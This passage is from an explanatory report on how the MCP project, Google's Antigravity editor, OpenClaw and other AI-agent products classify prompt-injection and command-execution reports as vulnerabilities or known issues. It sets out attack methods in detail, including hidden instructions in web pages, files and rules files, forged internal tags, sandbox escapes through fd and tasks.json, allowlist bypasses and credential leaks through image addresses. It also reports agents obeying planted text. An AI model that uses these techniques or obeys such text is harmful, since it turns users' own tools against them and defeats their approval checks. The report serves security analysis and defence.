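Flowise and Upsonic had tried to restrict the command. Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One permitted program was npx, which fetches and runs JavaScript packages. It has an option that runs any command given to it, and the researchers passed their own command through that option. This is argument injection, the same kind of flaw as in find_files and Anthropic's git server.

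Flyingpenguin considers this the most important case, because Flowise did what Anthropic says developers should do and still failed. The case is good evidence that checking the program's name is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a safe design. Cantina recommends having users pick from a catalogue of approved servers while the product looks up the full command itself, so that an attacker can't supply any part of it. OX gives similar advice.

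Upsonic kept the feature and added a warning in version 0.72.0.

#### Logged-in users

When an attack requires an account, whether it counts as a vulnerability should depend on what the account is meant to allow. PostgreSQL's argument about superusers applies to an administrator who is already allowed to install software on the server, but not to an ordinary customer who can take over a shared server.

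Bisheng is an easy case because anyone could register. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and AI models, let authenticated users add servers with any command. The fix restricted one of the routes, a function for testing a new server entry, to administrators. The function can still start programs, but only for people who already control the installation.

#### Injected text

Windsurf is the only product in the table that was attacked through a model. It is a code editor with a built-in agent that could write to the editor's MCP configuration. In OX Security's demonstration, the victim copies a legitimate-looking prompt from an attacker's website. When Windsurf requests content from the site, the site returns different content from what the victim saw, including a hidden instruction. The agent adds a server entry without showing the user the change, and Windsurf immediately runs the command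 in it.

OX calls this "zero-click", as LayerX did its calendar attack, though the victim has to copy the prompt first.

The researchers found the same route in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. OX Security says each tool asks for at least one approval before the agent edits the configuration, so the makers did not accept the reports. Google called it a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. Cursor replied that the user must accept the edit.

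Cursor, by contrast, has treated a change to the server configuration as a vulnerability when the user had not approved it. Cantina describes an advisory in which Cursor acknowledged that injected text could add a server entry and so run code. Cursor fixed this by requiring approval before the agent writes to the files that hold these entries. Both outcomes fit the rule that an edit is a vulnerability only if it bypasses the user's approval.

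That makes the content of the approval message important, and OX complained that a user may accept an edit without knowing what it contains. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires applications that offer one-click server setup to show the exact command in full, warn that it runs code and let the user cancel. But an agent editing a file is not obviously one-click setup, so an assistant could follow the guidance while telling the user only that a file is about to change.

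### The MCP security policy

The full security policy is the SECURITY.md file in the MCP specification's GitHub repository. It describes the trust model and lists behaviours that the project considers intentional and will not treat as vulnerabilities. The summary page for Anthropic's protocol lists authentication bypasses, injection bugs, sandbox escapes, session hijacking, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data as in scope if they come from flaws in the specification or the official SDKs.

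The summary lists attacks between the two ends of a stdio connection among the most common intentional behaviours. The application starts the server on the same computer, and both may have the same privileges. A malicious server can already run code because the application has started it, and a malicious application already controls the server, so neither gains anything by attacking the other through the SDK. Reports that one can only crash or stall the other are therefore out of scope, unless the same code is reachable over a network connection or the attack escapes a sandbox. The summary also says that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges must enforce the separation themselves.

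The argument about equal privileges is sound for applications and servers, but it doesn't cover the attacker OX describes, who is usually neither. A stranger who fills in LangFlow's form starts with no privileges on the machine and gets to choose which program runs as the server. For that case, Anthropic needs its other argument, that the application is responsible for keeping strangers away from the setting.

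The policy also has a procedure for flaws that affect several SDKs. Maintainers who receive a report check whether the other SDKs share the problem and coordinate the fixes and advisories. OX says it found the same behaviour in all ten official SDKs, so its report would have suited this procedure if the project had agreed that the behaviour was a flaw.

### Applying the rule on shared functionality

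Under CVE rule 4.2.14, if shared functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. MCP can be used securely because a developer can hard-code the command, as in OX Security's own example of intended use, or offer a list of complete commands. The rule therefore explains why Fay and Bisheng have separate identifiers instead of sharing one with every other product that has the same flaw.

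It explains less about the protocol, because it still allows a further identifier for an SDK with a dangerous default. OX could argue that developers get no warning, since the reference pages describe the command setting in a single sentence. But a programmer would hardly be surprised that a setting named "command" runs a command. ARMO, a security company that accepted the research as real, pointed out that configuration leads to execution in many places on a developer's machine. Git's configuration filters, which Cyata used against Anthropic's git server, are one example.

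A single identifier for the SDKs would also have been hard to use. Flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 repositories that depend on the MCP code. A scanner would have flagged every one that used an affected version, including programs that only ever start one fixed server, and there would have been no corrected SDK to install. Separate identifiers direct people to products where a stranger can reach the setting, but someone has to examine each product first.

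MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, was assigned CVE-2025-49596. OX Security lists it among earlier findings by other researchers that involved untrusted launch input. An application from the MCP project could thus be vulnerable through the stdio mechanism while the SDKs were not. The list also includes CVE-2025-54994, the port-lookup flaw in create-mcp-server-stdio, which does not belong there. In that case, a shell interpreted a tool-call argument after the server had started, so changing how an SDK launches servers would not have fixed the flaw.

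The rule also does not explain the rejected reports about coding assistants. Claude Code and Cursor use the same functionality as Windsurf, and the outcomes differed because of the approval step. Under the rule, LangFlow should have an identifier because it let any visitor run commands, but OX's advisory lists none for it.

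## Google Antigravity: one known issue and one rewarded bug

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on November 18, 2025. Within days, researchers showed that text written by a stranger could make the agent run commands on a developer's computer. Google publicly listed this as a known issue and declined to pay for further reports of it. In early 2026, Google fixed another bug that let injected text run commands, and paid the finder. Because Google judged both cases, differences between vendors' policies cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

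### The known-issues page

Antigravity's agent runs terminal commands through a general execution tool called run_command. At launch, users could choose between three settings for it. With "Off", the agent had to ask before running any command not on the user's allowlist. With "Turbo", it ran every command except those on a denylist. With "Auto", the default, the model decided whether to ask.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the default in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Instructions in a source file led the agent to download and run a script. Models often refuse such obviously risky commands, and he needed "a few tricks" to get both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to comply. He argued that a model's refusal is only a suggestion, not a security boundary.

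Rehberger found four other flaws. The agent obeyed instructions written in invisible characters, which a person reviewing the file would miss. It called the tools of any connected MCP server without asking, and the editor had no setting to require approval. It could also leak a project's passwords in two ways, by fetching a web address that contained them or by displaying an image from such an address. Rehberger had already reported both leaks in May 2025 to Windsurf, the editor that OX Security later attacked. Google had paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code.

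According to Rehberger, Google started the known-issues page after researchers began sending reports. The page had one entry on leaking data and another on running commands. Google gave the same reason in both: "Working with untrusted data can affect how the agent behaves." Google wrote that the agent was cautious about opening sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". In a Hacker News comment, software developer Simon Willison quoted the entry on commands, in which Google conceded that the agent "can be influenced to run malicious commands".

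Anthropic had defended Claude Desktop by pointing to the user's choices. Google did warn new users about data leaks, but on this page it admitted a weakness, which Willison understood it to be working on. Google paid only for the first report of a vulnerability, so reports of known issues earned no reward. That rule treats a later report as a duplicate, not as a mistake. Yet Google closed some of these reports as "intended behavior", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to fix the issues.

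The entry on commands applied only to the Auto and Turbo settings. Google asked anyone who could get commands to run with the setting on Off to "please file a report".

### Reports that Google already considered known

Adam Swanda, who writes the deadbits blog, found a more specific mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reproduces his account. Antigravity's built-in instructions told the model to expect messages from the application inside a special tag, to follow them strictly and not to mention them to the user. The editor did not remove this tag from web pages, so an attacker could put it in a page and the model would treat the text inside as coming from the application. Swanda's attack succeeded every time with the tag and less often without it. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a file, which the user still had to accept.

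Swanda reported this on November 19. Google replied the next day that the behaviour was intended, and linked to its known-issue entry on data leaks. Swanda thought the entry described something slightly different, but accepted that Google might want to treat all such injections as one risk. Removing the tag from outside text would have been easy and would have made the attack less reliable, but would not have stopped it, which may be why Google did not treat the tag as a separate bug.

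PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that got past two of the editor's restrictions. The security company used one-point type in an online guide to connecting Oracle software to hide instructions for the agent to collect passwords from the user's project and send them out. By default, Antigravity barred the agent from reading files on the project's git ignore list, which names files to leave out of saved versions and often includes the one with the passwords. Because this blocked the file-reading tool, the agent printed the file with a terminal command instead. It then used Antigravity's browser to open a web address containing the passwords. The browser had a list of permitted sites, but the default list included one that lets anyone record the requests sent to it.

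PromptArmor did not report the attack, because Google had already acknowledged the risk of leaks. That decision may have been too hasty, since the attack relied on the agent that controls the browser, which Google's page excluded from the known issues. On the other hand, Google had written that nothing enforced the limits on file access, even though the product has a setting to restrict it. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), an independent researcher's collection of reports to Google, describes getting past the same setting by asking the agent to empty the ignore list and then read the file.

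### Mindgard's backdoor

The AI security company Mindgard also sent Google a report on November 19. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a project containing a file of rules for the agent. Antigravity sent such rules to the model with every user message, along with an instruction to follow them "WITHOUT ANY EXCEPTION". Mindgard wrote rules instructing the agent to overwrite the editor's own MCP configuration with a file from the project. The agent did this after the user typed only "hi".

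From then on, Antigravity ran the attacker's program at every launch, even with no project open. Reinstalling the editor did not stop this, because the configuration file stayed on the computer. OX Security's later attack on Windsurf also worked by planting an entry for an MCP server.

Mindgard had set command approval to Off and barred the agent from files outside the project. The approval setting made no difference because the agent changed the configuration with a file-editing tool and never called run_command. The file restriction should have blocked the edit but did not.

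Google closed the report on November 21 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and linked to the known-issues page. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the case the same day. The page's entry on data leaks had mentioned only one route. On November 25, Google widened it to cover "tool invocation" and leaks "by other means". Mindgard complained that Google hadn't told it about the change. The new wording still covered only leaks, so it gave Google no better grounds for rejecting an attack that ran code.

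Mindgard published its findings that day. Google then told the company that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary. It added that the issue seemed "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", although a panel had yet to decide. Google thus withdrew its first classification, but there is no evidence that it fully reversed its position. Mindgard had reported neither a fix nor a payment when it last updated its account on December 8, 2025.

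Mindgard was unconvincing when it denied that this was prompt injection. It argued that the editor treats a project's rules as trusted instructions, but a stranger wrote those rules and the user may never have read them. It was plainly right about the Off setting, because Google had asked for exactly such reports. Users had little choice but to trust a project, because Antigravity's agent did not work in an untrusted one, and trusting one project hardly gives it permission to change what runs in all the others. Both points weaken the reply Google could have made, that the user had marked the project as trusted.

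### The file search tool and Secure Mode

Pillar Security found an argument injection flaw in Antigravity, like those in the find_files example and Anthropic's git server. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that the agent's find_by_name tool passed a search pattern to fd, a command-line program. One of fd's options runs a chosen program on every file it finds, and the tool accepted that option in place of a pattern.

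The attacker could name a program this way but not give it detailed instructions, because of how fd handled spaces in the value. The planted text therefore had to make the agent first create a file of commands in the project, which it was free to do, and then run a search that found the file and executed it.

By this time Antigravity had a Secure Mode, which limited network access, kept the agent from writing outside the project and ran terminal commands in a sandbox. The editor applied these checks to terminal commands, but it classed find_by_name as a built-in tool and ran it directly, so the program that fd started was outside the sandbox. Lisichkin confirmed that the attack worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the strictest combination available.

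Pillar reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, though CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* says January 6. Google accepted the report on January 24, marked the flaw fixed on February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26. Pillar published on April 20. Lisichkin does not give the amount or mention a CVE identifier.

In the first demonstration Pillar sent, the tester typed the instructions directly to the agent. Lisichkin later described how comments in a stranger's source file could deliver the instructions instead. Google therefore didn't need a demonstration with an outside attacker to accept the report. Swanda had shown text on a web page taking control of the agent, but Google had closed that report within a day.

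### Narrow tool, bypassed mode or easy fix

Users don't expect a file search to start a program, but run_command exists to do that. This difference explains why Google treated the search flaw differently from the known issue about commands, but it doesn't fit the other reports as well. One leak Rehberger reported used a tool that only fetches web pages. Google still treated the leak as a known issue, perhaps because the tool did no more than its stated job.

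Google accepted a later report from Pillar as valid, although it involved no misuse of a narrow tool's arguments. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an attack through a feature that Antigravity inherited from Microsoft's VS Code editor. A project can contain a file named tasks.json, with commands that run when someone opens the project. Antigravity stopped the agent from writing to several sensitive files in the same folder, but not to this one. Planted text could make the agent write the file, together with a setting that turned off the usual question to the user. The file-writing tool only wrote the file, and the commands ran outside the sandbox the next time the user opened the project.

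The mode an attack bypassed explains more of Google's decisions. Google's page listed attacks under Auto and Turbo as known issues and invited reports of attacks under Off. Mindgard's attack worked under Off, and Google reopened the case after Mindgard pointed out the mismatch. The search flaw bypassed both Off and Secure Mode. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Google classed the tasks.json attack and a second sandbox escape as "Other valid security vulnerabilities". The second escape exploited a Mac sandbox that allowed anything it did not specifically forbid.

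The mode cannot be the whole explanation, because Google has also paid for an Antigravity flaw that involved no mode. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) reports that the Mac version exposed a user's login token to other people on the same network. Google fixed this in January 2026 and paid a bounty. It dismissed a method of taking the token from a program's memory on the user's own computer, because its policy excludes attacks that are only local. Google therefore treats a flaw that lets an attacker cross from the network to the user's account as a vulnerability, whatever the settings. The author of a malicious web page also starts outside the computer, so on that reasoning Google could have accepted the reports it called known. Google comes close to conceding this on its own page, where it admits that the agent "can be influenced".

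A bypassed mode doesn't guarantee a quick fix either. Google downgraded both of the later Pillar findings because they were hard to exploit, requiring either social engineering or a user who trusts a project with injected text. But the search flaw, in the form that threatens ordinary users, also requires someone to open a stranger's file. The tasks.json attack further requires the user to reopen the project, which might justify a lower rating for that one.

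Google decides separately whether to pay for a report. ndevtk had described the tasks.json route in a collection dated March 2026, citing Google's invitation to report attacks under Off. The collection lists awards for its other three reports but none for this one. One award was $500 for a Gmail flaw that ndevtk marks "WAI", presumably "working as intended", so Google can reject a report's premise and still pay for it.

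The third explanation is that Google accepted the bug it knew how to fix. The search tool needed only the standard fix for argument injection, which Google made five weeks after accepting the report. Google had no comparable fix for a model that follows text on a web page. Odson and Morris (2026) make this argument in *Faking the Pipeline*, writing "There is no single line of code to patch here" about a leak they demonstrated in June.

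Their attack still used a route that Rehberger had described seven months earlier. A web page's title contained what looked like the log of a failed software build, with steps to repair it. The agent followed the steps, printed the secret values stored on the computer and displayed an image whose address included one of them. Google could have closed this route by blocking images from unknown sites, though the model would still have been easy to deceive. Rehberger had called the changes needed for safer defaults "relatively simple bug fixes".

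Adding one name to the list of protected files would have stopped the tasks.json attack, but Lisichkin argued that another file that runs automatically would eventually get through. He thought the editor should stop running configuration that an agent had written. An available fix may explain how quickly Google acted on the search tool, but it doesn't reliably show which reports Google considered valid, because some of the known issues also had simple fixes.

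### What later releases promised

Google probably added Secure Mode after launch, since Mindgard described a different mode, "Review-driven development", as the most restrictive in November. Once Google offered a mode that confined commands to a sandbox, a researcher could show that a command had escaped it. With the same injected text in the default configuration, a researcher could show only that the agent could run commands, which Google had already admitted.

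The terminal sandbox may have protected few users at first. Google's documentation, as quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, said it was off by default and available only on Macs, with Linux support to follow. DeepakNess turned it on but soon turned it off again because Antigravity kept asking him to run a command with administrator rights. A user who did the same would again have been subject to the issue described on the known-issues page.

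Google strengthened its promise in version 2.1.1, released on June 22, 2026. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, the agent must now get the user's confirmation before touching the folder that holds tasks.json. This applies only in "strict mode", which appears to be the later name for Secure Mode. VS Code's own agent already asked before editing such files when ndevtk reported the problem.

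A month after that release, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either of Pillar's later findings. For tasks.json, this conflicts with the forum reply, unless the new confirmation does not cover the attack or the article relied on tests of an older version. The reply does not suggest that Google fixed the Mac sandbox.

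The new confirmation's effectiveness also depends on what it shows the user. In Odson and Morris's attack, Antigravity requested permission to generate a "visual debug token" without showing the command or the address that would receive the secret, and the user approved. If strict mode lets the model describe a change to tasks.json in its own words, an attacker can try to control that description too.

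## OpenClaw: a written policy on what is not a vulnerability

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages for its owner. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces it to a November 2025 release called Clawdbot. The project became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on January 29, and gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks.

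OpenClaw's maintainers explain which reports they close, and why, in much more detail than Google did on its known-issues page for Antigravity. There are also hundreds of advisories about OpenClaw, so readers can compare the policy with what the maintainers did.

### One trusted operator per gateway

Each installation has a gateway, a program that receives messages, passes them to the model and controls which tools the model can use. Commands run on the gateway's computer or on a "node", another device that the owner has paired with the gateway. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway. That boundary contains either a single operator, who installs and configures the agent, or a team whose members trust each other.

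Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator, and everyone who can message the agent shares its authority to use tools. If someone in a shared Slack channel gets the agent to hand over a colleague's file, OpenClaw regards that as a consequence of sharing the agent. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

By default, the agent runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." The sandbox, which runs tools inside a Docker container, is also off until the operator turns it on.

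OpenClaw's default for commands seems to have been stricter at first. OpenClaw still says on its undated trust page that it denies commands missing from an allowlist and asks the user about them, but its *Exec approvals* describes "YOLO mode", with no prompts, as the default. In an April 2026 copy of the same documentation, OpenClaw wrote that this was "now the default host behavior", which suggests that the default had changed recently.

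OpenClaw first restricts who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and relies on the model last. On most messaging services, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Pairing doesn't stop injection through a web page or email that the owner asks the agent to read. OpenClaw acknowledges that injection can happen "even if only you can message the bot" and that the problem "is not solved". It describes instructions to the model as soft guidance and leaves hard enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and allowlists, all of which an operator can switch off.

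### The reports that OpenClaw closes

The September 2026 version of the trust model lists ten kinds of report that the maintainers normally close without action. Four of them are about missing protection between people who share a gateway, a separation OpenClaw never offered. For example, someone might report that one user can read another's conversations, or that a session's identifier does not work as a password.

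Three more entries concern pairing nodes. One covers reports that assume pairing a device should add a second approval step for each command. The other two cover reports that treat two features that can approve a new device automatically as vulnerabilities in themselves. Another two entries cover reports with no practical effect, such as a missing web encryption setting on a gateway that only its own computer can reach, or an unchecked signature in Discord code that the project does not contain.

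The remaining entry is "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass." Suppose an agent with the default settings reads a stranger's project and runs the planted program through a tool like run_command. The maintainers would close a report of this, because the operator had allowed commands to run without approval. If the operator had required approval and the planted text got the program to run without it, the same injection would be part of a valid report.

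One version of the security policy in OpenClaw's code repository also excludes reports whose only claim is that commands run on the host when the sandbox is off. It excludes complaints about settings with "dangerous" in their names, too, if an operator has chosen those settings.

The policy also excludes attacks that require write access to the agent's memory files. OpenClaw reasons that anyone who can edit those files has already crossed the operator's trust boundary. This reasoning is less convincing when the agent itself edits the files, because an agent that can write to its workspace could store an attacker's instruction there and follow it in a later conversation, even if the attacker never had access to the computer.

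The list of exclusions saves OpenClaw's maintainers time, much as MCP's list of intentional behaviours does. OpenClaw has no bug bounty programme, so the list has no effect on payouts. The maintainers complain of a large volume of "AI-generated scanner findings" and ask finders to show harm tied to a documented trust boundary and explain why none of the exclusions applies.

### From a blanket exclusion to a conditional one

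The policy was much blunter in February 2026. In release 2026.2.19, OpenClaw listed only three things as out of scope: exposing the software to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advised against, and "Prompt injection attacks". Read literally, the last item would have excluded even an attack in which planted text led an agent to break out of its sandbox.

An intermediate version kept the blanket exclusion and added entries on shared gateways and on OpenClaw's trusted local files. By February 24, the maintainers had added a list of common false positives, which included injection "without a boundary bypass". The blanket exclusion remained further down the same page, so the page contained two different rules for finders.

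A later version resolved this by excluding "Prompt-injection-only attacks (without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass)". There, OpenClaw wrote that the model "is **not** a trusted principal" and that finders should assume injected content can manipulate it. The security boundaries were the trusted host and configuration, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and command approvals, and injection was reportable when it crossed one of them.

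The new wording probably described existing practice better than the old wording did. In a February snapshot, when the blanket exclusion was still in force, Suwansathit and colleagues counted five advisories about text reaching the model's context. At least one related flaw led to a code change that month.

The condition has remained since then. The GitLab Advisory Database's *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs* (2026) reproduces an advisory, published on July 2, in which the maintainers accepted that a model could cause the gateway to send its credentials to an address the model had supplied. They added that intentional command execution remains trusted unless an attack crosses a separate "policy, approval, allowlist, sandbox, or auth boundary". The short form of the exclusion does not mention approvals or allowlists. In October, OpenClaw's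 *Security* overview still directed readers to the list of reports closed without action.

### The settings a model was not supposed to change

Advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, published on May 5, 2026, illustrates the condition. OpenClaw has a tool, also called gateway, that lets the agent change the gateway's configuration. An owner might ask the agent to use it to adjust the agent's prompt or switch to another model. Only agents working for the owner can call the tool, and a guard was supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings.

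The guard used a denylist, a list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the list did not keep up as the configuration grew. The model could change any new sensitive setting until someone added it to the list. A model steered by injected text could therefore alter how commands ran, where credentials went or which policies applied, and the changes would survive a restart.

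The maintainers had tried to repair this guard days earlier. OSV's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), dated April 25, lists unprotected settings for the sandbox, plugins, authentication and MCP servers. Version 2026.4.20 dealt with that report but kept the denylist, which version 2026.4.23 replaced with an allowlist. The agent can now change a few settings for prompts, models and when it responds to mentions in group chats. The guard blocks changes to everything else, including any new setting a developer forgets about.

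The stricter rule also blocked harmless requests. OpenClaw's August release notes for *v2026.8.1* include a fix that adds changes to the default model to the allowlist and has the agent explain why it refuses other changes.

The two advisories have quite different ratings for similar flaws. The April one scored 6.0, or medium, while the May one was rated high, and the scorer's recorded answers give it a score of 8.8. The April scorer assumed that a user would unwittingly take part in the attack and that private data was not at risk. The May scorer assumed the reverse on both points. The May flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-45006 on May 11. OSV's *Unsafe Config Mutation via Gateway Tool Denylist Bypass* (2026) says it lets "compromised models" write unsafe changes.

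The maintainers explained that a tool reserved for the owner could still have a serious vulnerability because the owner is trusted but "the model/agent is not a trusted principal". The guard was "the explicit model-to-operator boundary" for changes to the configuration. This is consistent with the policy's exclusion of prompt injection, because OpenClaw does not guarantee that a model will resist planted text. The vulnerability was that the guard failed to stop a model from changing settings that OpenClaw had said models could not change.

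However, an agent with the default settings could probably have made the same changes another way. It runs commands without approval prompts, and the configuration is an ordinary file on the owner's computer, so an attacker could use planted text to make the model edit the file directly. The maintainers would presumably close a report of that attack, since it would use only the command execution that the operator had allowed. The guard mainly protects operators who have blocked or sandboxed commands but left the gateway tool available. Treating the two reports differently is consistent, but an owner whose settings have been changed might not see why the route matters.

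In February, OpenClaw had fixed another way around its limits. An agent's tool accepted a gateway address from the model, and the software would send its access token to that address. An attacker who received the token could log in and rewrite the list of approved commands. Suwansathit and colleagues found that these flaws, each rated moderate or high, together gave an outsider a path from a tool call to running commands on the host. The fixes restricted the address and stopped remote callers from changing the approvals.

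### The study of 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University examined 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They sorted the advisories into ten categories by the part of the system an attacker would exploit. They mapped each category to the stages of an attack, taking five stages from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and adding one for manipulating what the model reads. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix. Parts of the detailed analysis still use figures from an earlier February snapshot of 190 advisories.

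| Part of the system | February snapshot | Full set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 |
| Execution policy | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Agent's context window | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Model provider | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |
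| Total | 190 | 470 |

Execution policy, which decides whether a command may run, accounts for 77 advisories, or 16%. The agent's context window, the text the model reads, accounts for 11, or 2%. These figures can understate how much of a problem prompt injection is for OpenClaw, because a report that the maintainers close for showing only injection never becomes an advisory. An attacker can also use injection to reach a flaw in another category, as with the gateway's settings.

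#### Text that reached the model by the wrong route

Four of the advisories the researchers describe concern places where an outsider's text could enter the model's context: Slack channel descriptions, headers from an error-logging service, the names of linked resources, and parts of file paths. The developers had treated all of these as information and had not considered that someone could write instructions there. OpenClaw added the Slack text to the system prompt, which normally contains the operator's own instructions.

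A related flaw affected messages between agent sessions. OpenClaw stored them as if a user had typed them, so a manipulated agent could give orders to another agent in the user's name. The fix labels each message with its source.

These cases are harder to reconcile with the exclusion, because an instruction in the name of a Slack channel does not get past a login, a tool policy or a sandbox. The GitLab Advisory Database even lists an OpenClaw entry whose summary describes the impact as prompt injection that "may alter agent behavior". The maintainers seem to have enforced a further limit, missing from their short list, that text from outside should not reach the model labelled as the operator's or the user's.

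When Adam Swanda reported that a web page could imitate Antigravity's internal messages, Google called the behaviour intended. OpenClaw, by contrast, removes similar markers from outside content because some self-hosted models would treat them as the start of a new speaker's turn. This removes one way of making a stranger's text look official, but it does not make a model immune to injection.

#### Why a command's text is not enough

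An operator who turns off YOLO mode can have OpenClaw compare each command with an allowlist and ask about any that aren't on it. The comparison starts from the command's text. Suwansathit and colleagues found that many of the 77 execution-policy advisories came from the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by reading it. They examined three bypasses that the maintainers fixed between February 22 and 24.

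One case involved a command split across two lines. Inside double quotes, a Unix shell removes a backslash at the end of a line and joins that line to the next. OpenClaw's checker treated the backslash and line break as an ordinary escaped character, so it missed a second command that appeared only after the shell joined the lines.

Another involved BusyBox, a program that contains many small Unix tools, including a shell. The first argument determines which tool runs. If an operator chose "allow always" for a command that used BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw saved the approval for the BusyBox program as a whole. The agent could later run any command through that shell without another approval prompt.

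The third exploited abbreviated options. OpenClaw allowed the program sort but blocked an option that makes it start another program. Many GNU programs, including sort, accept any unambiguous abbreviation of an option name. The checker blocked only the full name, so the abbreviation passed. This is argument injection, as in the find_files example.

In each case, the checker and the program that received the command interpreted the same text differently. The maintainers fixed each difference separately, and for BusyBox they had to write a new module. The researchers recommend that OpenClaw interpret commands as the shell would, or run approved programs directly without a shell. Bypassing the shell would prevent the split-line attack, but not the attack that uses an abbreviated option, because sort interprets that option itself. Bypassing the shell did not protect Anthropic's git server either.

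Even a perfect reading of a command would not show everything it will run. A command to build a project runs whatever the build file contains, and a command to run a script depends on the script and the code it loads. OpenClaw says its approvals do not model every way an interpreter can load code, and it recommends a sandbox where the operator needs a strong boundary. Configuration settings are much easier to protect because each has a fixed name that an allowlist can include or omit.

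More bypasses appeared after the study. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53866* (2026), published in June, describes a flaw that lets "authenticated operators" run shell commands without the expected approval, and scores it 7.6. But OpenClaw already trusts its operators, so the flaw makes more sense as a danger from a manipulated model. The August release notes include fixes for bypasses that use split words and abbreviated options, the same kinds of trick the maintainers had dealt with in February.

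Human approval also depends on the command text. The GitLab Advisory Database's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026) describes how OpenClaw shortened very long commands on the approval screen but ran them in full, so a person could approve a command without seeing the harmful part at the end. OpenClaw calls approvals "guardrails", the word that Desktop Commander's maintainer used to play down similar bypasses. But OpenClaw treated this failure as a vulnerability and published an advisory.

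### Fewer promises, fewer vulnerabilities

If a vulnerability is the failure of a stated limit, a maker can have fewer vulnerabilities by stating fewer limits. OpenClaw's change of default shows how this could happen. When the software asked for approval before running an unlisted command, planted text that avoided the prompt would have bypassed a stated limit. With prompts off, the same text can trigger the same command without bypassing an approval step, so there is no vulnerability to report even though the user has less protection.

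The 77 advisories on execution policy also support the objection. Most of them could exist only because OpenClaw offered a way to restrict commands. An agent that ran every command without checking would have no allowlist to bypass, and someone who compared it with OpenClaw by CVE count might choose the more dangerous product.

The best reply, judging by OpenClaw's documentation, is that a maker should promise only what its software can enforce. Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, and a guarantee that fails would give users false confidence. OpenClaw tells operators that the model can be manipulated, gives them a sandbox and approvals, and fixes those controls when they fail. Its advisories also suggest that it has not tried to keep its vulnerability count low, since it keeps adding limits that researchers can test.

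OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* announced one of these, an optional "auto" mode for commands. Commands on the allowlist run immediately, and a separate model reviews the others. It can approve a single low-risk command, and it refers anything uncertain to a person. The reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the folder and an automatic analysis of the text, so it has some of the problems that the Texas A&M researchers described. OpenClaw kept YOLO as the default, on the principle that it should protect people "without taking away operator choice."

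This reply defends the exclusion for prompt injection well, but it defends the default less well, because operators who never opened the settings may not know they had a choice, unlike those who deliberately turned prompts off. In its October overview, OpenClaw describes its defaults as "conservative" and tells users that with them "you are in good shape". The defaults it gives as examples concern who can reach the agent, and do not protect an owner who asks the agent to summarise a malicious web page.

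The trust page makes this worse by stating that unlisted commands need approval. Such inconsistent documentation would make it harder to rely on the CVE rules' exception for well-known defaults. OpenClaw has the allowlist and approval step that Vibe-Trading lacked, but neither is on by default.

The August release lets people choose read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, and reserves full access for administrators. Existing sessions with no permission mode keep their earlier settings, so upgrading does not restore approval prompts for an owner who has been running in YOLO mode.

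## How bug bounty programmes draw the line

OpenClaw's maintainers don't pay for reports, so they only have to decide which ones deserve a fix. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have to decide which to pay for. Apart from occasional special campaigns, none of the four pays for a report that only shows a model writing something it shouldn't. They differ over what else an attacker has to achieve, and over how much responsibility falls on a user who has relaxed the settings.

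### What an injected prompt has to achieve

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs its own programme and has the most detailed rules on injection. It does not pay for a report showing only that untrusted content can influence Copilot's output, even if the content is invisible to the user. The finder has to show a concrete effect, such as exposing another repository's data, gaining privileges, or triggering an action without a confirmation that GitHub requires. If the user accepts a change that Copilot has described, GitHub considers the result the user's decision.

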